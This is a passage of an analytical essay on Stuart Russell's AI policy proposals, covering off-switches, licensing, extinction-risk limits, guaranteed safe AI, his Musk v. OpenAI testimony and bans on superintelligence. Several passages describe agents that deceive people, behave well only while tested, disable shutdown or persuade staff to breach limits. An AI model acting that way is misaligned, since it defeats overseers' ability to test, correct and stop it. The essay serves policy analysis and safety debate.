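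A developer would also need a demonstrably effective way to shut down the system and every copy of it, and would have to use it if, for example, the system began to replicate. The off-switch game addresses whether a capable machine would let anyone do so. In the December statement, Russell extended this duty to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator turn it off. But he told the Senate in the same statement that removing the safeguards from an open-source model is trivially easy, and someone who can do that can presumably delete the termination code as well.

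For this reason he also wants controls in the hardware. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Today's computers run any program they don't recognise as malicious, but Russell wants them to run only those they can confirm are safe. At first a chip might only check for a digital signature from an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Eventually each program would carry a proof that it is safe. Proofs can be very hard to find, but a machine can check a finished one quickly. Russell prefers proofs to signatures because they require no licensing authority, which would have a great deal of power over what people could run on their own computers.

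He recently returned to the idea in an interview reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He said that freely available models might within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, because users could remove the safeguards and design biological weapons. He suggested that manufacturers build an unremovable security lock into chips. The lock would not affect chips already in use, so it would probably come too late for the danger he describes.

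Russell proposed several less drastic rules in his July testimony. People would have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. Researchers would get access to systems that interact with large numbers of people, and companies would have to label machine-generated content. Russell also wanted a new federal agency with the power to write rules, since the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. He pointed out that the European Union had to add a new section to its AI Act because its drafters had not considered language models.

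### Agents that nobody would be allowed to build

Russell's testimony mostly concerned what developers must show before release. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article he co-wrote for *Science*, goes further. It discusses *long-term planning agents*, which choose the plans they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and to escape their control if it gets the chance, for the same reason that the coffee robot has one to disable its switch.

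Tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, because the agent may recognise that it is being tested. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) compares this to how people behave in job interviews, and adds that an agent could behave well until a date by which its developers would have released it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also want mandatory reporting, so that regulators know who has those resources.

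This follows from the argument about fixed objectives, but it is hard to apply because "sufficiently capable" has no obvious boundary. A satnav plans ahead and is harmless. By 2026 companies were selling language models that work on a single task for many hours, and training them with rewards for finishing long tasks moves them closer to what the article describes. A regulator would have to set a threshold before anyone knew where the danger began, probably using a crude measure such as computing power.

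*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a second article in *Science* the same year, takes a more gradual approach, calling for rules that become stricter as systems become more capable. Its 25 authors, including Russell, want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. For exceptionally capable systems, they want governments to be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. Russell co-wrote both articles, which are compatible if long-term planning agents are the first systems to reach the point where development has to stop.

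### Who has to prove what

If a company's tests show neither that a new model is dangerous nor that it is safe, in most countries the company may release it, and anyone who objects has to find evidence of harm. Under Russell's principle, the company could not release the model until it had evidence that the model was safe.

One reason to put the burden on developers is that they have the money. Russell told the July hearing that no government agency could match the resources going into these systems, as FedScoop (2023) reported. An agency that had to find every fault itself would always be behind, but it could more easily judge a case the developer had made. OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results was roughly what Russell wants, except that the company set the standard and judged the result itself.

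Regulators in other industries often express the standard as a number. Aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers don't test an aircraft for that long, but calculate the risk by combining known failure rates. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Neural networks do not have separate parts with known failure rates, so developers can't do the same calculation. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell said companies must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but conceded that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI.

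### One in 100 million

Russell has nevertheless named a figure for the acceptable risk of human extinction. Lawyers questioned him under oath in December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an extract in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the risk the human race would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He wanted the risk from AI to be no greater than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats. In a press interview that month, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he gave a range of one in 100 million to one in a billion.

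The same interview gives estimates by the heads of AI companies: 25 per cent for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 per cent for Musk and 10 per cent for Sundar Pichai of Google. A risk of 10 per cent is ten million times one in 100 million, but Russell's limit applies to each year and the leaders' estimates generally do not. If the 10 per cent is spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 1.05 per cent a year, because ten years at that rate leave a 90 per cent chance of survival. The table shows how many times each estimate exceeds Russell's limit, depending on the period it covers:

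| Estimate | All in one year | Over ten years | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Amodei) | 25 million | 2.8 million | 290,000 |
| 20% (Musk) | 20 million | 2.2 million | 220,000 |
| 10% (Pichai) | 10 million | 1.0 million | 110,000 |

The lowest estimate in the table is more than 100,000 times the limit, so the risk would be far too high even if the estimates were badly exaggerated.

These estimates could also be worth very little. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people who give them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99 per cent, and LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Russell told the lawyers that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from, and that reliable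 ones were very difficult to produce, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. His argument does not depend on the estimates being right, since he asks whether developers have shown that the risk is below the limit, and clearly they have not.

The limit itself is debatable. An article in Scientific American argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction. Suppose that each year of delay means 10 million deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points (10 million ÷ 8 billion). When the risk is 10 per cent, a few years of safety research could easily achieve that. But the same reasoning would not justify waiting until the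 risk had fallen to the limit of one in 100 million.

Russell's figure therefore needs further support. He could say that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, or that a company has no right to impose even a small risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. The second reason is closer to how people treat the risks of flying. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Few passengers would accept that risk in exchange for a faster journey.

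### Proofs about a model of the world

If tests can't show that a very capable system is safe, developers need some other kind of evidence. *Guaranteed safe AI* is an attempt to provide it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others, uses the term for a system that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Producing the guarantee takes three things:

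- a *world model*, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, including every future effect that matters for safety;
- a *safety specification*, which states a property that the system must have;
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system has that property if the world behaves as the model says.

The guarantee can be a formal proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of failure.

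Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a 100-litre tank. According to the world model, water flows in at no more than 6 litres a minute and the open drain removes 10. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. The system checks the level once a minute and keeps the drain open whenever it finds 90 litres or more. A verifier can prove that this meets the specification. If the level is just under 90 at one check, it can't be above 96 at the next, and with the drain open it then falls by at least 4 litres a minute.

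Now suppose a second pipe bursts and water comes in at 12 litres a minute. The level can rise from just under 90 to nearly 102 between checks, and the tank overflows. The proof was correct, but it assumed a tank with one pipe. This is the most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI, because the world contains many hazards that nobody has thought of, and a superintelligence might well create new ones.

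*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers two replies. The first is to make the model pessimistic where feasible. If the engineers had allowed for 15 litres a minute, fitted a larger drain and opened it at 80 litres, the tank would have survived the burst pipe, although it would normally have held less water. The second is that the model does not have to describe the whole world, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and where the system will be used. To guarantee that a program never opens a network connection, engineers need an accurate model of the computer but can ignore the psychology of its users, unless the program is capable of persuading an employee to make the connection for it.

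Russell's case against fixed objectives starts from the premise that people cannot write down everything they care about, and the same problem applies to a safety specification, which people also write down. Unlike an objective, a specification can be narrow and still useful, as in "Never copy yourself to another computer". But a machine that pursues a faulty objective within such limits can still ruin whatever the limits don't protect. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore better suited to enforcing red lines than to showing that a system is beneficial, and Russell would still need something like an assistance game for the second task.

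Of the three parts, the verifier has probably gained most since 2024. AI systems have become good at mathematics, as Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows, so finding a proof is less of an obstacle than it was. But these systems can only prove what somebody has stated mathematically, so the model and the specification are the harder parts.

Work on models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment in a form that a verifier can analyse. It cites research in which the learned model's error could be measured, which lets a proof allow for it. If the estimate of 6 litres a minute might be wrong by 2, engineers can check that the tank is safe at 8. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review that cites 163 works, warns that accurate predictions are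 not enough to make a system safe. Errors can also enter through what the system observes, remembers or does, and can persist when it updates itself. Yu leaves open which measurements would connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation. The method looks promising for systems with a limited job, such as controlling a drain, but nobody has a world model good enough to guarantee much about a general-purpose assistant.

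### Russell's evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

In 2026, a judge had to decide which of Russell's views on AI risk a jury could hear. Musk had accused OpenAI, which he co-founded as a non-profit in 2015, of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. His lawyers called Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. In a motion to exclude him, OpenAI called Russell a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. But OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same warning about extinction as Russell.

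Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the motion in March, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She found Russell qualified and admitted three of his four opinions: that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks unless people learn more about how it works and how to control it, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks.

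The judge excluded the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them. She held that an expert cannot simply repeat what others have said, and that the unsupported figures might unfairly prejudice the jury. At an earlier hearing, OpenAI's lawyer had attributed to Russell a risk of 1 to 3 per cent a year for ten years, according to Local News Matters. That adds up to between 10 and 26 per cent over the decade, so the yearly figure looks very much like the industry leaders' estimates divided by ten.

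Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then argued that the order covered only numbers and that Russell could still mention the danger. On 30 April the judge ruled out any discussion of catastrophe or extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, as quoted in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She added that a federal court might one day hold such a trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she also found it ironic that Musk was building the same technology.

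Russell testified on 4 May. He described discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who had developed psychosis, and said that a "winner take all" struggle over AI threatened humanity. "Whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage," he told the court, according to SecurityWeek, and he expected its lead to grow. He also said there was a "tension between the pursuit of AGI and safety". eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that this did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular promise. Russell had not assessed the company's internal safety policies.

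The nine-member advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so its verdict did not resolve any questions about Russell's evidence. The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.

The March ruling is more relevant to his proposals because both deal with who must provide reliable evidence. The court excluded the subject of catastrophe because the side that wanted to raise it had no sound estimate and so could not show that its evidence was reliable. Russell's rules would place that burden on developers, keeping a model off the market unless its developer had reliable evidence of safety, including a sound estimate.

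### The case against the rules

Opponents of licensing often say that it protects large companies. A $20 million safety case would be a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. Russell's comparison with restaurants does not answer this objection, because ten permits are much cheaper than proof that a neural network will never break into another computer. His ideal of software that carries its own proof would remove the need for a licensing authority, but somebody would still have to pay for the proof. The objection is also awkward for him because he told the court that the winner of the race would have too great an advantage. Rules that only three or four companies could afford might make it easier for one of them to win. He could limit the expensive requirements to the most capable systems, which small companies can rarely afford to build.

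A second complaint is that nobody can measure the safety of AI, so no developer could comply. Russell would agree with much of this, but conclude that developers should not release systems whose safety they cannot measure. Nobody would let an airline carry passengers if it could not say how often its aircraft crashed. This argument is convincing for systems that might escape human control. It is much less convincing for an ordinary chatbot, which can do some harm but also helps many people, and which society can correct after release. His testimony proposed the same basic requirements for all AI systems, and they would be easier to defend if they depended more on how much damage a system could do.

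The objection governments take most seriously is that rivals abroad would gain. Russell accepts that companies are in a race that none of them can leave on its own. Whitworth reports that one chief executive told him only governments could stop it, but did not expect them to act without a Chernobyl-scale disaster. In February 2026, Russell said that the heads of AI companies wanted to disarm but could not do so unilaterally (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He was speaking at a summit in New Delhi, where he also asked governments to pull the brakes, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

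National rules might only move the race elsewhere. In *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI* (Faggella), Russell compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. He thinks countries could agree on general principles first and leave the harder problems for later. In his 2023 testimony, he argued that agreement should be possible because every state wants AI to remain under human control, and he cited the treaties on ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear safety as precedents.

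How good this answer is depends on whether governments believe that the first country to build superintelligence would control it. If they do, each has a strong reason to cheat on an agreement. Russell believes that nobody could control it, which would make winning the race no better than losing. A government that understood this would have no reason to race even if its rival did, so in his view the situation is not really a prisoner's dilemma. The practical difficulty is to persuade several governments of this at the same time and to let each check that the others have stopped.

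### Which proposals have become law

By late 2026 legislators had adopted some of Russell's milder rules but not his main principle. The European Union's AI Act gives people the right to know when they are dealing with a machine. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also order a model off the market. These provisions resemble his proposals for registration and withdrawal. However, companies need neither a licence for these models nor prior approval to release them, and the Act sets no numerical limit on the risk.

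California came close to adopting his off-switch rule in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to the open-source copies that worried Russell. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a weaker one that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

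By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", an article in the newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, much like the agency Russell asked for in 2023. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Russell's main principle, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three had become law. If the MONITOR Act passed, its effect would depend on what the regulator did when the evidence was inconclusive, which is likely to be most of the time for the most capable models.

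## The call to prohibit superintelligence

Most of Russell's rules for developers concern what a company must show before it releases a model. In October 2025 he signed a call for a rule that would apply earlier, a prohibition on building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organised the Statement on Superintelligence and published it on 22 October. Russell, one of the institute's scientific advisers, was among the first to sign and defended the statement in the press release.

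### What the Statement prohibits

In one sentence, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it: a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

The strictest word in the Statement is "development". A company could not make a superintelligence even to test it, whereas medicines regulators let a company make a new drug and test it on volunteers, and forbid only its sale before approval. The prohibition would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on sale, and FLI wrote in the preamble that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity.

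The text contains no rule for deciding when scientists agree. Suppose that 850 out of 1,000 AI researchers thought superintelligence could be built safely, and that Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the other 150. Some people would call that a broad consensus and others would not. Many of the best-informed researchers also work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, so the result would depend on whose opinions were counted. The phrase "will be done" also makes the test harder, because scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that developers would follow it.

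"Public buy-in" is vaguer. It could mean a referendum, an act of parliament or a run of favourable polls. The public could be the people of the country where the developer works, or everyone on Earth, since everyone would bear the risk.

The threshold for superintelligence is also uncertain. FLI's preamble refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which FLI republished in March 2026, put the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at 60 tasks out of 100 would meet the second definition but fall well short of the first. If those 60 tasks included hacking, persuasion and AI research, the system might be dangerous enough to worry about.

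Russell told a committee of the UK Parliament that if people define autonomous weapons so strictly that hardly any could qualify, for example by requiring human-level intelligence, there is nothing left to ban because "you have already defined the empty set". A prohibition on superintelligence could fail in the same way if it applied only once a machine had outperformed everyone at everything, because by then it would be too late.

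FLI had a reason to leave out the details. It wrote in the preamble that it aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that each of them would know the others did too. A single sentence could attract both Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, who would probably not have agreed on a regulator's powers. This is a fair defence of a petition, but legislators would have to add the missing details to turn it into law.

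### Is it a ban?

In the press release, Russell described the call as a demand for proper safeguards on a technology that its own developers think has a real chance of wiping out humanity. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense."

Almost everyone else called the proposal a ban. In the same release, Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that experts "want to ban it". The institute's newsletter for that month was headed *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the news coverage included Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

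Russell reads the prohibition as a condition that companies could in principle meet, and this reading has some merit. Untested aircraft may not carry passengers, yet nobody calls this a ban on aircraft, because manufacturers know what they have to demonstrate and regularly succeed. Russell sees superintelligence in the same way. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that companies should not be trying to build AGI "unless they already have a solution" to the problem of keeping control.

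Unlike an aircraft maker, who can build and fly a prototype, a developer of superintelligence would have to persuade scientists that it was safe before building it, using theory and evidence from weaker systems. Russell hopes for theorems that would persuade them. If nobody ever proves such theorems, the prohibition amounts to a permanent ban.

The signatories don't agree on whether the condition can be met. In the press release, Bengio described what scientists would have to work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he evidently thinks it possible. But the actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, the condition can never be met, and the Statement is in effect a call for a permanent ban.

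Russell's description also leaves out the second condition, public support, which is separate from adequate safety measures. Even if scientists proved that superintelligence was safe, the prohibition would remain if the public still didn't want it, perhaps for fear of losing their jobs. The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary, but meeting them may not be sufficient.

The Statement therefore calls for a ban that could be lifted, though it is unclear whether the conditions for lifting it can be met. Russell is right that he isn't asking for a permanent ban, but wrong to suggest that the text asks only for safety.

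### Three earlier petitions

Russell had signed milder documents before this one:

| Date | Request | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Researchers and, in effect, funders |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, and governments if they refused |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular |
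| October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until both conditions hold | Nobody in particular, though only governments can prohibit |

FLI organised the 2015 letter, and Russell helped to write the research agenda that came with it. Thousands of people signed, including many who worked at AI companies, because it didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything. It was also the most successful of the four at getting what it asked for. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for safety research that month, and by the summer the institute had chosen 37 projects to fund, including Russell's.

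FLI also published the letter of March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available. The signatories wanted laboratories to use the six months to agree on shared safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. This is probably why the 2025 Statement does not ask companies to hold back voluntarily.

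The third text was a single sentence that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised it and checked the signatures by e-mail or personal contact. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Russell and Norvig among the signatories. Britain announced an international summit on AI safety the following week. At the summit that November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test such models. The statement may have helped, but governments were already worried, so it is hard to know how much.

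The heads of the three companies had signed a sentence saying that AI might cause extinction, but none of them was among those who launched the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Russell's critics could take this as a sign that he had moved to the fringe. He could answer that a prohibition follows from the sentence the company heads had signed.

### What Russell wrote about bans in 2019

In *Human Compatible*, Russell considered a ban on general-purpose AI, his usual term for AGI, as one answer to the gorilla problem, and saw two main obstacles. The technology would be worth so much money that companies and governments would disregard objections. A ban would also be difficult because progress came mostly from researchers solving mathematical problems on whiteboards, and nobody could know in advance which equations to forbid. Even work on innocuous tools, such as journey planners, tended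 to produce techniques that brought general-purpose AI closer. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would end progress in AI, and wrote that if that were the only way to solve the gorilla problem, it would not be solved.

Elsewhere in the book he rejected the idea that nobody can control research, pointing out that biologists had refrained from making heritable changes to human DNA. But he also quoted with approval a joke by the blogger Scott Alexander that sceptics about AI risk and believers in it differ only in emphasis. Both think that a few bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but sceptics stress the second point and believers the first.

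Between the book and the Statement, Russell changed his mind about whether a prohibition was practical. The difference between halting all AI research and prohibiting one kind of system explains the joke in the book, but not the main passage, which was already about general-purpose AI. He changed his mind fairly late. In 2022 he still called the momentum apparently unstoppable, and he signed the pause letter in March 2023.

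His reasons for doing so were probably sound. The fact that AI research can be done on a whiteboard is now less of an obstacle, since the most capable models depend on enormous numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. By December 2023 he was proposing controls in the hardware. The money at stake has become a bigger obstacle, and his only new answer to it is public pressure.

Russell's view of superintelligence has changed much less. In both 2019 and 2025 he was willing to let people build it if they could show they would stay in control of it. In 2019 he expected researchers to produce a safe design in time, and by 2025 he wanted a law in case they did not.

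### Signatures and the poll

More than 700 people had signed the Statement when FLI published it. The institute put the total above 15,000 in a post that day, and by the end of October it was almost 65,000. An undated count on the Statement's page is 71,390, including 5,000 signatures from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition. By late 2026 the total had passed 130,000.

The signatories' identities are more informative than their number, which mostly reflects publicity. FLI's October newsletter lists eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of the US Congress from both parties, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list shows that people from both parties and several professions share the concern. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because only a small minority of the signatories have studied how to control AI.

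FLI published a poll of about 2,000 American adults alongside the Statement. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the press release described as unregulated development. Seventy-three per cent supported robust regulation, and 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

In a random sample of that size, the margin of error on the last figure is about 2 percentage points either way. The wording of the question could easily matter more. Few people will say they like "unregulated" development of anything, and a question that mentioned cures for cancer or competition with China might have had a different result. Tegmark went further than the poll allows when he said that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which counts people who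 were undecided or wanted only modest rules as opponents of the race. The relevant figure is 64 per cent, which is still a large majority.

### Objections and replies

Opponents first object that a prohibition would sacrifice enormous benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He was responding to an American bill, but his argument applies equally to the Statement.

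The signatories reply that people can have most of these benefits without superintelligence. Fry said there was no need for it, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari called it "completely unnecessary" and preferred controllable tools that help people now. Today's models are partial evidence for this view, since they already speed up research but don't meet the Statement's definition of superintelligence. But they are general-purpose models, and their developers are using them to build better ones. It is no easier now to tell a useful tool from a step towards superintelligence than it was when Russell wrote about journey planners. Nor can he easily claim that the benefits are small, because he has put the value of general-purpose AI at thousands of trillions of dollars. His better argument is that people would still get the benefits after a delay, but would lose them permanently if they lost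 control of AI.

Another complaint is that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm that AI already does. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers said this about the pause letter in 2023, citing the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. The criticism applies less to the Statement, because its preamble begins with economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, and mentions extinction last. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed it, complained in the press release about companies that "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising. Russell also proposes a right to know when one is talking to a machine. Still, a legislature has limited time, and a law on superintelligence would do nothing about the harms that AI already causes.

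The most common objection is that countries which obeyed a prohibition would be overtaken by those that didn't. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who has introduced a British bill on the subject, answered it in an article for PoliticsHome. He argued that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else, rather than a weapon that a country could wield. A signatory writing for RUSI, a British defence institute, also concluded that governments should prevent superintelligence outright instead of expecting industry to stop taking such risks.

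Russell makes the same argument, but governments that are not persuaded will want to verify what their rivals are doing. A critic may reasonably doubt that they can, because a program emits no smoke or radiation that would reveal it.

### How governments could enforce it

The usual proposal for enforcing a prohibition is to monitor the computers used for training. California's 2025 law on the largest AI models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of that size would take it about 2.9 million days. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. A building like that would be difficult to hide from a tax inspector, and harder to hide from an intelligence service.

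Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for Britain, the government would designate the main suppliers of computing power for AI. Each supplier would have to keep a register of its customers, how much computing power each one received and, as far as it knew, what the customer wanted it for. Suppliers would also have to report regularly to the government and tell it if they suspected a customer of breaking the law. Banks already do something similar to catch money launderers.

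A limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to a tenth, 3,200 chips would be enough in the same illustration, and many more organisations own that number. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would restrict more and more harmless work. AI that speeds up AI research makes this happen sooner. A developer might also get more out of an existing model by running many copies of it for longer, without another large training run.

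ControlAI's draft therefore covers "precursor skills" as well as computing power. These are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence: breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data. If a developer's work materially improved one of them, the law would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, but a prosecutor would also have to show that the developer had unreasonably disregarded that risk. Intentional work on automating AI research would be a crime in itself.

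The maximum sentence for that, or for developing superintelligence, would be life imprisonment. Companies would face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would order the models destroyed. These penalties are severe enough to deter executives. The precursor rules would be much harder to apply fairly, because a model that gets better at finding and repairing flaws in software generally gets better at exploiting them too.

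No national law can enforce a prohibition by itself. A company that was refused chips in London could rent them in another country, so enforcement would need an agreement among at least the countries that make the chips and those with the largest data centres. Chip production is concentrated enough to make such an agreement imaginable, although nobody has negotiated one.

### From petition to bills

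In March 2026 a coalition including FLI and ControlAI published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its clause on superintelligence repeats the Statement's call for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and strong public support. The endorsing organisations range from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Congress of Christian Leaders. Neither CHAI nor the IASEAI, the association Russell heads, is among the 42 organisations displayed at the top of the declaration.

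British politicians had begun to discuss the idea by then. In December 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) set out Sobel's case for outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence. The following month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers in the House of Lords what plans they had for an international moratorium, in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on 8 September 2026.

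Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They came from all the main parties and included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, Stan (2026) reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The government refused to support the bill, saying it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate on the bill for 13 November. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

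In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who violated it could go to prison for up to 20 years. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

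Both bills had to define superintelligence, and they did so in very different ways. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, include any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks:

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Can the prohibition end? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in |
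| US bill, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | No, it is permanent |
| UK draft, 2026 | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | No such provision among its stated purposes |

The American definition is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and some people would say that it already covers the best language models. It risks banning far too much, which is the opposite of the mistake Russell described to Parliament. The British definition suits his argument better because it concerns a machine's power to escape control, not how clever it is. It would allow a system that surpassed every living mathematician but could do nothing else.

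Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) found another problem in the American bill, which also prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors had announced that today's models can automate such research, so by their own description they would outlaw systems already in use. Supporters may reply that they intend this, given that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If so, they are proposing to stop current development, which is a much bigger step than the Statement's signatories endorsed. In November Casar suggested a shorter bill limited to AI that improves itself, and hoped that some Republicans would support it.

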